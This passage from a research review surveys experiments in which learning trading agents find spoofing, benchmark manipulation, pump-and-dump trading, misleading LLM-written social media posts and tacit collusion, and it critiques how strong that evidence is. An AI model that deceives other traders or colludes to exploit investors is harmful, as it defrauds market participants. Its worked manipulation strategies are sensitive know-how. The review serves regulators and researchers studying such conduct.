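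| Learner, 750 shares | 23,644 | 63,851 | −118,565 | 466 | 1,493 |
| Learner, 1,000 | 100,450 | 20,455 | −293,520 | 1,223 | 3,818 |
| Learner, 1,250 | 119,480 | −73,265 | −499,619 | 1,875 | 7,025 |
| Learner, 1,500 | 120,997 | −101,012 | −546,697 | 2,068 | 7,732 |
| Learner, 2,000 | 96,195 | −143,260 | −614,292 | 2,523 | 8,627 |
| Learner, 2,500 | 61,764 | −214,718 | −756,587 | 3,413 | 10,510 |

At its best, the learner made more than 200 times as much as the honest strategy. At four of the six sizes, it also beat both the fixed spoofing strategy and the original hand-written spoofer, which made $88,985 a day.

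Because high profit alone would not prove that the learner was spoofing, Byrd scored its orders with a neural network trained to recognise the hand-written spoofer. The learner's average detector activation was 0.755, against 0.842 for the hand-written spoofer and 0.000 for the honest strategy. The score measures resemblance to the spoofer, not the share of orders that were false. Further evidence comes from a control learner that had the same information but could not post or cancel low bids. It made $405 a day, and its activation was practically zero.

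The learner's profits peaked with false bids of 1,500 shares and fell with larger ones, even though the order-book traders kept losing more. Byrd reports that the learner suffered rare but catastrophic losses, probably when another trader sold into its false bids. Larger bids would increase those losses.

### Where the money went

Byrd's figures are averages per trader. Multiplying each by the number of traders of that type and adding the results gives a total close to zero in every row, as it should in a market where traders only pass money to one another. The totals for each type therefore show who gained the money that others lost, and surprisingly little of it went to the spoofer.

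The learner's profit from spoofing was a small fraction of what other traders lost, so a regulator who judged the harm by that profit would greatly underestimate it. With 1,000-share bids, the nine slower order-book traders lost a combined $2.64 million a day. The learner kept about 4 per cent of that, while zero-intelligence traders received $1.9 million and value traders $0.6 million. With 2,500-share bids, the order-book traders lost $7 million, and the learner's share was below 1 per cent.

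Byrd suggests that the other traders gained because the order-book traders had been exploiting them and no longer could. The table does not support this very well, because nine of the ten order-book traders were already losing money when the honest strategy was in the market, and the zero-intelligence traders were already slightly ahead. It seems more likely that the deceived traders paid inflated prices to whoever was selling, usually someone other than the spoofer.

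The profits also depend on victims who never adapt. No trading firm would lose $290,000 a day for long without changing its program, and when Wang and colleagues let simulated traders choose their strategies, some stopped relying on the order book. Byrd's result is good evidence that a simple learner can find spoofing within ten days of practice, but much weaker evidence of how profitable spoofing would remain. The later studies described below examine other forms of manipulation, so they don't test either point.

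### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

Benchmark manipulation can also benefit traders who take no part in it. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a small market with ten background traders and one manipulator. Each trader arrives about 50 times in a session and offers to buy or sell one unit, and none can hold more than ten units. At the end, the exchange calculates the benchmark as the volume-weighted average price of all trades, which is the simple average because every trade is for one unit.

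The manipulator's total gain is

$$V = V_{\text{market}} + \psi\beta$$

where β is the benchmark and ψ is the manipulator's outside holding, set at either 40 or −40. When ψ is 40, raising the benchmark by one point earns 40 points outside the market. The manipulator's position inside the market can never be more than a quarter of that size, so it can afford some bad trades.

The 2019 manipulator followed a hand-written rule: it calculated a price as a zero-intelligence trader would, then shifted it by a fixed amount in the direction that helped its outside holding. Shearer and colleagues let it choose shifts of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 points on an asset worth about 100,000. They looked for equilibria by running at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies they sampled. The manipulator chose 2,500 in an equilibrium of every market they tried, whether prices were calm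 or volatile and whether traders' information was good or poor. Presumably the largest shift lost more in bad trades than it added to the payout.

As expected, the manipulator lost on its trades but more than made up for it by moving the benchmark. The background traders were best placed to notice the manipulation, but they had no reason to complain because they gained when the manipulator overpaid or sold too cheaply. Total gains from trade inside the market still fell, since some units ended up with traders who valued them less. The main losers were outside the market, holding the other side of contracts tied to the benchmark.

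In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) extended the study to manipulators trained by deep reinforcement learning. They report the same pattern of gains and losses, in which the manipulator gives up trading profit for a larger benchmark payout.

In Byrd's experiment, the reward contained only trading profit and fees, and deception turned out to be a good way to raise it. Here the reward includes the benchmark payout, which directly rewards moving the price. The learner still has to find out which orders move the average and how much to lose on them, but the designer has already built in an incentive to change the benchmark. This makes the experiment a weak example of a program finding an unforeseen loophole, though a realistic picture of a trading desk with a conflict of interest.

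### Buying slowly and selling fast

A round trip can be profitable without an outside holding or any trader who reads false signals. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, replaced the other traders with a formula for price impact, the effect of an order on the price. If the trader buys a quantity *v* at step *t* (or sells, when *v* is negative), the market price S and the price the trader pays are

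$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v_t)\,|v_t|^{\delta} + \sigma\xi_t \qquad\qquad \tilde S_t = S_{t-1} + \kappa v_t$$

The term with θ is permanent impact, which stays in the price. The term with κ is temporary impact, the extra cost of trading a large quantity at once. The last term in the first equation is random noise with volatility σ.

When δ is below 1, permanent impact is concave, so doubling an order less than doubles its effect on the price. Tsaknaki and colleagues use δ = 0.1, where an order six times as large moves the price only 1.2 times as far. A trader can exploit this by buying in many small orders, each of which lifts the price almost as much as a big order would, and then selling in a few large ones. The rules require the trader to start and finish with zero holdings, so any expected profit must come from the trader's own effect on the price.

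The paper solves the case with only two speeds. The trader buys α at each of the first *n* steps out of T, then sells equal amounts at each of the remaining *m* = T − *n* steps until nothing is left. The expected gain is

$$E = A(n)\,\alpha^{1+\delta} - B(n)\,\alpha^2$$

$$A(n) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta n\left[n + 1 - (m-1)\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^{\delta}\right] \qquad B(n) = \frac{\kappa n T}{m}$$

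and the best buying speed for a given *n* is

$$\alpha^* = \left(\frac{(1+\delta)\,A(n)}{2\,B(n)}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\delta}}$$

The paper's main example has T = 21, δ = 0.1, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003. Trying every *n* from 1 to 20 shows that *n* = 18 is best. Then A = 0.01495 and B = 0.0378, which gives α* = 0.184. The trader buys 0.184 units at each of the first 18 steps and sells 1.10 units at each of the last three.

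Each purchase raises the price by about 0.000084, so the price is up 0.00152 when the buying ends. Including temporary impact, the trader has paid an average of 0.000773 per unit above the starting price. The three sales bring in an average of 0.001088 per unit above the starting price. The difference is 0.000315 per unit, for an expected gain of 0.00104 on 3.30 units.

This profit is very sensitive to the shape of the impact. With δ = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the best two-speed round trip earns only about 0.00006. With δ = 1, the formula reduces to

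$$E = \left(\frac{\theta}{2} - \kappa\right)\frac{nT}{m}\,\alpha^2$$

which is negative for these values of θ and κ, so every such round trip loses money.

### Learning the trade or estimating the market

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a DDPG learner on 500 episodes of 21 steps. At each step, the learner received its holdings, the time and the price as inputs and chose a quantity. They compared it with a method that used the correct equations but had to estimate δ, θ and κ from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. An optimiser then calculated the best strategy for those estimates. The team repeated the estimation 100 times because its results varied so much, then tested each strategy on 1,000 new simulations.

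The table shows the average gain per round trip in ten-thousandths, the unit in which the worked example earned 10.4.

| Method | σ = 0.002 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two speeds, true parameters | 13 | 14 | 32 |
| Numerical optimiser, true parameters | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Estimates from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Estimates from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| DDPG learner, 500 episodes | 5 | 5 | 11 |

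The apparent rise in profit with volatility is noise. The learner's gains were statistically significant at low and intermediate volatility (p = 0.001 and p = 0.01) but not at high volatility, where no other method made a reliable profit either. The two-speed strategy's gain at high volatility is so small relative to the price noise that confirming it would take roughly 80,000 round trips.

With equal amounts of data, learning beat estimation at all three volatility levels. According to the paper's abstract, the model-based approach wins when volatility is low. It needed ten times as much data to do so. At intermediate volatility, Tsaknaki and colleagues also count the 5,000-order estimates as significantly profitable, but only 5 per cent of those repetitions produced an average significantly different from zero, about what chance alone would produce.

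The estimates failed because noise made the parameters hard to measure. At intermediate volatility, estimates of δ from 500 orders averaged 0.79, when the true value was 0.1. The estimate of κ had a standard error as large as κ. Some repetitions must have put the cost of fast trading close to zero, and a strategy based on those estimates would trade far too much. The learner did not need to estimate any of these parameters.

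It is harder to say how much the learner discovered. It settled on buying for 20 steps, and then the round-trip rule forced it to sell everything at the last step. Under the two-speed formula, 20 equal purchases and a single sale can gain at most 5.1 ten-thousandths. The learner averaged 5, which is close to that maximum but roughly half of what the best two-speed strategy would earn.

The reward raises a further doubt. The paper gives it as

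$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2$$

which credits the learner with the price of whatever it buys, although buying costs money. Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that this favours buying. When they reversed the sign of the first term, the learner sold for most of the session instead, with the forced purchase at the end. That mirror-image strategy is equally profitable in this market. So the reward at each step picked the direction, and the rules supplied the closing trade. What the learner seems to have added was to trade steadily in one direction and to keep its trades small, after starting out much more aggressively.

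It is also unclear which volatility is realistic. The high figure comes from Microsoft's share price in April 2018 and measures volatility over the whole life of a large order, but the simulation applies it to each of the 21 steps. Spread across the steps, it would be about 0.0037 per step, close to the intermediate level at which the learner succeeded.

### Trend followers and social media posts

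Pump-and-dump usually relies on other people buying after the price has begun to rise. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, built this response into an artificial market with 900 background traders, including trend followers. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe the outcome as a pump-and-dump pattern that works through feedback with the trend followers.

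The trader learned through a genetic algorithm, which scores many candidate strategies, keeps the best, and makes new ones by combining parts of those and changing them at random. Mizuta's search took 15 million runs of the market, with 800 trading times in each. The resulting trader amplified swings in the market price, and Mizuta calls its trades "nothing but market manipulation".

As a control, Mizuta repeated the search as a backtest, in which the trader's orders had no effect on prices, and it found no manipulation. This result was inevitable, because a trader who can't move prices can't profit from manipulating them. A firm that trains and tests a program only on recorded prices therefore won't see it learn manipulation, but the same program might behave differently if it kept learning in a live market. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes newer simulations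 in which several learners together take advantage of price followers.

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a learner a direct way to influence opinion. The simulation replays five days of real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund. A TD3 learner trades in this market about every 30 seconds and can hold or owe at most 1,000 shares. Each time, it chooses how many shares to buy or sell and a number from −1 to 1 that sets the tone of a social media post. A language model, Llama 3.2, writes the post based on that tone and some recent orders.

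A second trader reads a sample of posts about once a minute, measures whether they are mostly positive or negative, and trades on the assumption that the price will follow. The learner's reward is the percentage change in its portfolio's value. It receives no instruction to mislead anyone and no explanation of what its second number means.

Byrd ran 180 trials in which the learner could not post and 180 in which it could. Its average profit rose from $533 to $803 a session, or about 50 per cent, when it could post. Profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the learner was using its posts to push the other trader in a profitable direction.

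The evidence for this is weaker than the 50 per cent figure suggests. The trader that read the posts lost only about $2.50 more per session, while the learner gained $270 more. Nearly all the extra money must have come from the replayed historical orders, which cannot respond to anything. Results also varied widely from trial to trial. If the trials are treated as independent, the standard error of the $270 difference is about $200, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A comparison matched by stock and day might be more precise, but the paper reports no significance test. The paper also tests the learner only on the hour of data used to train it.

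Another useful control would be a learner that posts in a randomly chosen tone. If it earned just as much, the learned tone would not explain the profit. The experiment shows that a trading program can control a language model and earn more while doing so, but not whether the program learned to manipulate the reader of its posts.

### How much the designers supplied

These experiments are easier to compare with the two models from the previous section alongside them.

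| Study | What the program chose | What the designer had supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Honest or manipulative trades | A complete spoofing action that always worked |
| Cartea and colleagues | Small, large or market orders | A large order whose only special use was to tilt the book |
| Byrd, on spoofing | When to use six ordinary actions | The size and price of the bid, a re-post action, and ten traders to fool |
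| Shearer and Rauterberg | How to trade | A reward for moving the benchmark |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | A quantity at each step | Concave impact, a compulsory round trip and a reward that favoured one direction |
| Mizuta | Trades at up to 800 moments | Trend followers |
| Byrd, on posts | A quantity and a tone | A posting tool and a trader that believed the posts |

Byrd's spoofing learner had no ready-made spoofing action, so it had to put together its own sequence of actions, and only the final sale brought a profit. This was a discovery, but the list of available actions was short and included every one the sequence needed.

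Mizuta's study and that of Tsaknaki and colleagues gave their traders no deceptive orders. The traders manipulated the market only through the timing and quantity of their purchases and sales. In both cases, though, the designer had built a weakness into the market. This is unavoidable to some extent, because a program cannot learn to exploit a market without one. How far these results apply to real trading therefore depends on whether real prices and traders have the same weaknesses.

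None of these studies shows a learner discovering layering, and several of the designs rule it out. The market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model can post only one order at a time, at the best price. The traders in the 2019 benchmark model cancel their old orders before placing a new one. Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulated market has no order book. Byrd's spoofing learner could perhaps have accumulated several bids as the price moved, but it could not choose a different price for each, and Byrd does not report that it built up layers. To learn layering, a program would need to control the price, size and cancellation of each order separately, in a market where several modest orders fooled other traders better than one large order.

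## Experiments with several learning traders

The learners in the previous section faced traders that followed fixed rules. When several traders learn at once, the best strategy for each depends on what the others have learned so far. Without deceiving anyone, they can all end up earning more than they would under competition by trading less aggressively.

### The original experiment with sellers

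This research is modelled on experiments with markets for ordinary goods rather than shares. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning sellers repeatedly set prices against one another. The sellers could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. The result held despite differences in cost and demand, changes in the number of sellers and several kinds of uncertainty.

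Later studies have adopted their measure of success:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here π is the average profit the sellers reach. π<sup>N</sup> is the profit in the competitive Nash equilibrium, where no seller could gain by changing its price alone. π<sup>M</sup> is the profit they would earn acting as a single monopolist. A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel.

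High profits can have many causes, so Calvano and colleagues also forced one trained seller to cut its price. Its rival temporarily cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, October 2026) repeated this test and found that the rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much as the first seller had, which made the original cut unprofitable. A seller that never punishes would also follow a price cut part of the way, because a somewhat lower price is then its most profitable reply. In this market, it would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times the original cut, so only the reaction beyond that counts as punishment.

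### Two traders who know what an asset is worth

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) moved the question to financial markets. They built on Albert Kyle's 1985 model, in which a trader with private information has to trade cautiously because large orders reveal that information.

In each period a new short-lived asset appears, with a value *v* that varies around an average of 1. Two informed speculators know *v* exactly. Noise traders buy or sell a random amount with standard deviation σ<sub>u</sub>. A third group, the information-insensitive investors, buys when the price is below average and sells when it is above, with a strength ξ. A market maker sees only the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, *y*, and sets the price at

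$$p = \bar v + \lambda y$$

where v̄ is the average value and λ is the effect of one unit of orders on the price. The market maker estimates λ from past trading, aiming to limit both its own inventory and its pricing errors.

For two speculators, the competitive and cartel orders are

$$x^N = \frac{v - \bar v}{3\lambda} \qquad\qquad x^M = \frac{v - \bar v}{4\lambda}$$

so a cartel trades three-quarters as much as competitors do. In the main experiments ξ is 500, which makes λ almost exactly 0.002. If the asset is worth 1 more than average, the formulas give the following results before noise.

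| Orders | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 167 (competition) | 0.67 | 55.6 each |
| Both buy 125 (cartel) | 0.50 | 62.5 each |
| One buys 167, the other 125 | 0.58 | 69.4 and 52.1 |

Each speculator earns more by buying 167 than 125 whatever the other does, but both earn more if both buy 125 than if both buy 167. A speculator who buys 167 while the other buys 125 gains 6.9 once. Each later period of full competition, in which both buy 167, costs it 6.9 if the later assets are equally far from average. With a discount factor of 0.95, one such period is not quite enough to deter a speculator from switching to 167, but two are.

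Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learners that observed the current value, the previous value and the previous price. They ran 1,000 simulations of each market and stopped each one only when no speculator's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. With little noise (σ<sub>u</sub> = 0.1), the average score was about 0.75.

A perfect cartel of two speculators earns only 12.5 per cent more than two speculators who compete, so a score of 0.75 means profits about 10 per cent above the competitive level. The speculators chose from 15 order sizes, ranging from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the competitive one. By the formulas above, two speculators who picked from this list at random would score about 0.68, and two who always picked the middle order would score 0.75. The score alone is therefore not enough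 to conclude that the speculators learned to cooperate.

A control experiment is much more convincing. Dou and colleagues hid the previous period's price from the speculators, so that neither could react to what the other had done. The score fell to zero, meaning that the speculators competed fully. The learners and the orders they could choose from were the same as before, so their earlier restraint must have depended on watching the price.

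### Punishment through the price

The speculators cannot see each other's orders, but when there is little noise, they can infer from an unusually large price movement that somebody traded aggressively. In a price-trigger strategy, each speculator trades cautiously while prices stay within a normal range and competes fully for a while after a large movement.

To test for this, Dou and colleagues inserted an unexpected noise order after training. When the order was 0.25 per cent of a speculator's usual order, the speculators did not react on average. When it was 2.5, 11.5 or 15 per cent, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts in all three cases, and reacted more weakly for one more period. This pattern is consistent with a threshold rather than a reaction proportional to the order's size.

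They then forced one speculator to trade too aggressively for a single period. It made extra money at the other's expense. In the next period both traded aggressively, and both were worse off. The results fit economic theory well, but partly because the authors chose the theoretical threshold, length and probability of punishment to match the simulations. They set the probability at about one in three. They describe the outcome as only approximately a Nash equilibrium.

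Dou and colleagues give a rough three-step explanation of how Q-learners can arrive at such a strategy without any representation of a rival.

1. Early in training, the speculators trade mostly at random. Against a random rival, aggressive orders earn more on average, so both speculators come to rate them highly whatever the previous price was.
2. As the randomness fades, both trade aggressively. This produces large price movements, and they settle into competition. Because competition pays poorly, they learn a low value for any situation that follows a large price movement.
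3. Sometimes the previous price movement was modest. An aggressive order in that situation leads back to the low-value one, so its estimated value keeps falling. The estimates for cautious orders hardly change, because the speculators seldom place them. Eventually the cautious orders look better, both speculators switch to them, and the higher profits confirm the choice.

Aggressive trading is still the highest-rated response to a large price movement, so any deviation triggers it. This punishment is left over from the competitive stage of training, and the algorithm has no representation of rivals, promises or threats.

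### Giving up on profitable orders

Price-trigger strategies need low noise and many information-insensitive investors. Noise must be low because a speculator cannot detect a rival's order when random trading dominates the price. The number of information-insensitive investors matters because it affects how the market maker sets prices. When there are many, the market maker can set prices mainly to balance orders, so the price follows those orders closely. When there are few, the market maker concentrates on inferring the asset's value from the orders it sees. Informed speculators then have to keep their orders small enough to hide among the noise, so the price again reveals little about what any one of them did.

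Profits stayed above the competitive level in these markets too. With ξ at 500, nearly all simulations showed price-trigger behaviour at low noise and almost none did at high noise. The score was nevertheless high at both noise levels and lower in between. Dou and colleagues attribute the high-noise result to over-pruning, their term for learners abandoning aggressive orders after unlucky losses.

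The earlier example shows how this can happen. With σ<sub>u</sub> = 100, a typical noise order moves the price by 0.2, which changes the profit on an order of 167 by about 33 and the profit on an order of 125 by 25. The larger order's average advantage is only 6.9 if the rival is cautious and 3.5 if the rival competes, so a run of bad luck can easily hide it.

Underestimates of an order's value last longer than overestimates. If bad luck pushes the estimate for the larger order below the estimate for the smaller one, the learner stops placing the larger order and gets no further results that would correct the mistake. When good luck makes the larger order look too valuable, the learner keeps placing it, and the new results bring the estimate back down. Large orders also have more variable profits, so the learner is more likely to stop placing them. Random exploration could lead it to try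 them again, but exploration decreases as training goes on.

Dou and colleagues repeated the forced deviation in this setting. The deviating speculator made extra money, and its rival did not react. The deviator then went back to its cautious order because one good result was too little to change what it had learned. The speculators' patience also made almost no difference to their profits, whereas at low noise more patient speculators colluded more. This difference is expected if the threat of later punishment matters only at low noise.

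The learning rate α, which Dou and colleagues call the forgetting rate, strongly affected the score at high noise. With a high rate, each estimate depends on a few recent results. The score rose from 0.1 or 0.2 at the lowest rate tested to 0.8 or 0.9 at the highest. At the second-lowest rate it was between 0.5 and 0.7, no higher than random orders would score, so the evidence for a real bias towards caution comes mostly from the higher rates.

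When noise is high, a speculator with a lower learning rate (α) can exploit a rival with a higher one. In the most unequal pairing, the speculator with the lower rate scored 1.2 and its rival 0.1. But when Dou and colleagues let the speculators learn their own α, both tended to settle on high values rather than compete by lowering them, and this kept their joint profits high.

### Who pays, and what happens to prices

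At low noise, each speculator earned about 54 per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. Each speculator would have earned about 49 under full competition, so collusion accounts for only around 5 of the 54. With σ<sub>u</sub> at 100, the speculators earned about the same, but 20 of their combined profit came from noise traders and 88 from the information-insensitive investors. With σ<sub>u</sub> at 250, the noise traders lost 125 and the information-insensitive investors gained 16.

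Collusion also makes prices less informative, because informed traders trade less on what they know. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness by the variance of informed orders relative to noise orders. A perfect cartel of two would place orders three-quarters of the competitive size, which would reduce this measure by 44 per cent. In the worked example, the price stops 0.50 short of the asset's value under a cartel and 0.33 short under competition. Liquidity also falls, in the sense that the market maker has to absorb more of each additional noise order.

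More speculators improved liquidity and informativeness relative to a cartel in both kinds of market. The score also fell at low noise once there were four or more speculators, but at high noise it rose with their number, although the paper's theory predicts a fall.

### Telling punishment from failure to learn

Since both mechanisms can produce the same profits, researchers have to look at what would happen if somebody deviated. Tran and Yu set out the test most carefully:

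1. Train the agents, then make two copies of the market that share every later random draw.
2. In one copy, force one agent to compete harder for a single period.
3. Compare the rival's later actions in the two copies.
4. Add up whether the deviation paid.

If the agents enforce a cartel, the rival punishes the deviation by reacting more harshly than a trader maximising current profit would, and the deviation loses money. If the agents have only failed to learn, the rival carries on as before and the deviation makes money. Dou and colleagues also retrained the agents without memory of past prices, which shows whether the high profits depend on the punishment.

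Tran and Yu ran the test on Q-learners in a Kyle market without information-insensitive investors. The learners cut their trading below the competitive level by 86 per cent of the gap between that level and a cartel's. When one learner deviated, its rival never reacted, and the deviating learner gained 23 per cent of one period's competitive profit. Learners that cared only about the current period, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, cut their trading even more. With very little noise the rival did react, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable. These results support the over-pruning account and fit Dou and colleagues' claim that price-trigger collusion needs plenty of information-insensitive investors.

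Tran and Yu also trained small language models to trade by reinforcement learning. One model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to order exactly the asset's value as stated in its prompt. Two traders with this habit have a collusion index, based on how much they trade, of

$$\Delta = 4\left(1 - \frac{\sqrt 2}{s}\right)$$

where *s* is the volume of noise trading relative to the variation in the asset's value. The same habit looks perfectly competitive at *s* = 1.41 and like a full cartel at *s* = 1.89. In the experiment *s* was 2, and the traders earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would. The rival's reaction to a deviation was exactly zero, and the model traded the same way when it was alone in the market.

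Tran and Yu's pricing experiments come even closer to a controlled comparison. A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep its price high but never to punish price cuts. The same model, trained instead against a rival that kept undercutting it, learned to match price cuts in full. When they paired each version with a copy of itself, both pairs earned 96 per cent of the possible cartel gain, and nobody could have told them apart by their prices or profits. Yet undercutting was profitable in the first pair and lost money in the second. Only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced this kind of enforcement, and cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable.

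### Deep learning agents

Two studies from 2026 used neural networks instead of tables and found punishment too, though in favourable conditions.

Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained pairs of agents that each had to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. Every sale lowers the price for both, so each agent has an incentive to sell before the other. They would do best jointly if each sold ten units at every step. The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation, which improves a neural network's policy in small updates, and they could see past prices and their own past trades within each session. In all ten training runs, both agents had lower costs than in the Nash equilibrium, though higher than if both had sold evenly.

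To find a profitable deviation, Koulouris and Campajola trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the learned selling schedule. They then forced one of the original agents to make the new agent's first trade. The other agent responded by selling faster from the second step to the fifth, which pushed the price down while the deviator still had units to sell. The deviator's resulting loss exceeded its gain in every run, whichever agent deviated. Other selling plans would have earned the punishing agent more while hurting the deviator less, so the response was not simply its most profitable reply.

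Earlier research had found that agents can end up with high profits just because they explore too little, so Koulouris and Campajola checked the training records. The agents had tried trades both larger and smaller than the Nash quantity at every step where they had a choice, and their joint costs had repeatedly come close to the Nash level, so they had experienced competition and moved away from it. The experiment's main weakness is that the simulated price had practically no random movement, which let each agent infer the other's trades from it almost perfectly. This matters because noise eliminated punishment in Dou and colleagues' market.

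The other study, *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026), trained four generators to bid in a small simulated power network using TD3, the method with two critics. The generators did not communicate when bidding, but their critics could use joint market information during training, so they learned less independently than the agents in the other studies. The researchers trained them in 18 versions of the market and picked the three most suitable for testing. In all three, prices were higher than they would be if every generator bid its true cost.

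In two of the three markets, both with low demand, the other generators lowered their bids after a forced deviation and later raised them again. In a longer test, each generator in turn switched to the bid that would earn it the most immediately. The first to switch gained, but profits then mostly fell below their original level. The third market, with medium demand, showed neither pattern. Its high prices probably came from limits on the transmission lines, which leave some customers with few alternative suppliers.

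Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then retrained the generators with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. In the two low-demand markets the punishment disappeared, but bids did not systematically fall. In Dou and colleagues' low-noise result, by contrast, profits dropped to the competitive level once the speculators could no longer see past prices. Much of the high price in the generators' markets apparently did not depend on punishment, so finding that traders learn to punish is not enough to show that punishment keeps prices up.

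### Two market makers spoofing together

Learning agents might also coordinate conduct that is illegal even when one trader does it alone. Cartea and colleagues added a second market maker to their 2023 spoofing model. A large order from either market maker unbalances the order book for both, so each can benefit from the other's false order. If they post large orders on opposite sides, the effects cancel out.

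In the offline version, each market maker used the best strategy for a market where it was alone. In the online version, each started with that strategy and kept updating it by Q-learning while the other was present. The table shows the average number of spoofing sequences over 50 half-second steps, with the first market maker's count before the second's. The first is ten times as averse to holding inventory as the second.

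| Stock and starting inventories | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, both 0 | 30.7 and 32.8 | 21.3 and 32.1 |
| Amazon, both 4 | 16.2 and 18.3 | 1.2 and 15.2 |
| Amazon, 4 and −4 | 22.1 and 18.3 | 1.1 and 14.4 |
| Cisco, both 0 | 40.9 and 41.0 | 32.6 and 39.8 |
| Cisco, both 4 | 9.4 and 8.7 | 0 and 14.9 |
| Cisco, 4 and −4 | 21.1 and 19.7 | 0 and 14.5 |

When both market makers started with no inventory, they kept spoofing often and benefited from each other's false orders. When they started with inventory, the first almost stopped spoofing and, according to Cartea and colleagues, benefited from the second's spoofing sequences instead. They interpret this as the market makers learning to coordinate so that their large orders do not cancel out. In the online runs that started with inventory, no large orders cancelled out at half-second intervals. Results were mixed at one-second intervals,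 where the share that cancelled out rose from almost nothing to 2.3 per cent for Amazon with opposite inventories.

Learning together changed who spoofed, but the two market makers combined spoofed less after learning online than before, for both stocks and at all three time intervals and all three starting positions. It is uncertain how much of the change came from having a rival, since Q-learning at a fixed rate (here 0.125) could by itself stop detecting the small advantage of a false order. The right comparison would have been a lone market maker that also continued with Q-learning, but the lone market makers in the study used exactly calculated strategies.

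Cartea and colleagues also did not test whether their market makers punish a rival that stops cooperating. The market makers see only their own inventory and the current imbalance of the order book, so they have little means of recognising such a rival. Their behaviour can fairly be called coordination, but the experiment gives no reason to call it a cartel. Such coordination would still make enforcement harder, because the trader who profits from a false order may not be the one who placed it.

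### Is it collusion?

Fortune (2025) reported Dou and colleagues' findings as trading bots forming "price-fixing cartels". Aaron Brown objects to this kind of language in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025). He counts 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in Dou and colleagues' paper, and points out that its abstract denies any "agreement, communication, or intent". He argues that collusion means a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, and that the researchers have therefore ruled out what they claim to have found.

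Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour and explicitly set aside the intent that legal definitions emphasise. Under their definition, traders collude if they earn more than in the competitive equilibrium and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Fortune reports that they think such research can help regulators find gaps in existing rules. If the law targets agreements but the same harm can arise without one, that gap is the reason to study the problem.

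Brown's objection is weak against price-trigger strategies, which fit the usual meaning of tacit collusion because each speculator's restraint depends on how the other would respond. It is much stronger against over-pruning. Dou and colleagues count over-pruning as collusion because their definition does not require punishment, but these speculators forgo profits that no rival would stop them from taking. Tran and Yu reserve the term "collusion" for outcomes that somebody enforces, and by that definition the high-noise result is a shared mistake. It may cost other investors as much as collusion would, but the remedy would differ, since a better learning algorithm could correct a mistake but might only make a real cartel more stable.

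In workshop comments that share the paper's title, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang asks whether an algorithm that behaves as economic theory predicts has "truly" learned the theory's principles. Tran and Yu would answer that this doesn't matter, because a rule that merely copies the rival's last price can enforce a cartel if it makes cheating unprofitable.

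Yang's practical doubts are harder to dismiss. He asks whether firms would train for so long, and whether market conditions would stay the same while they did. At one trade per second, even the shortest of Dou and colleagues' runs would take 231 days of nonstop trading. Traders could practice that much only in a simulator, and the firm that builds it decides how rivals behave. That choice matters, because in Tran and Yu's experiments the same pricing model learned to ignore price cuts or to match them depending on the rival it trained against.

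## Fines, costs and the contents of the reward

Most of the traders described so far manipulated the market because it raised their reward. An obvious remedy is to change the reward, either by adding a penalty for manipulation or by removing whatever makes manipulation profitable. Nearly all the evidence on such changes comes from researchers recalculating the best strategy under the altered reward, rather than from training runs.

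### A fine on every manipulative action

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues tested a fine in their grid model, where a trader in the top left square can reach the target in two trades by spoofing or in four by trading honestly. When they raised the cost of every manipulative action from 1 to 4.53 and solved the model again, only honest actions were optimal.

The action values show where this number comes from. A spoofing action that costs *c* takes the trader to a square worth 18, one trade from the target. With the discount factor of 0.95, the two options are worth

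$$Q(\text{spoof}) = -c + 0.95 \times 18 = 17.10 - c \qquad\qquad Q(\text{honest}) = 12.58$$

so spoofing stops being worthwhile once *c* exceeds 4.52. In every other square manipulation had at best tied with honesty, and the smallest surcharge would have broken those ties. The size of the fine therefore depends entirely on how long the honest detour is from one square. Two more trades on that detour would raise the necessary cost to 7.70.

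Pinging required a cost of 4.91. Because pinging is not generally illegal, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues describe this as a higher transaction cost instead of a fine.

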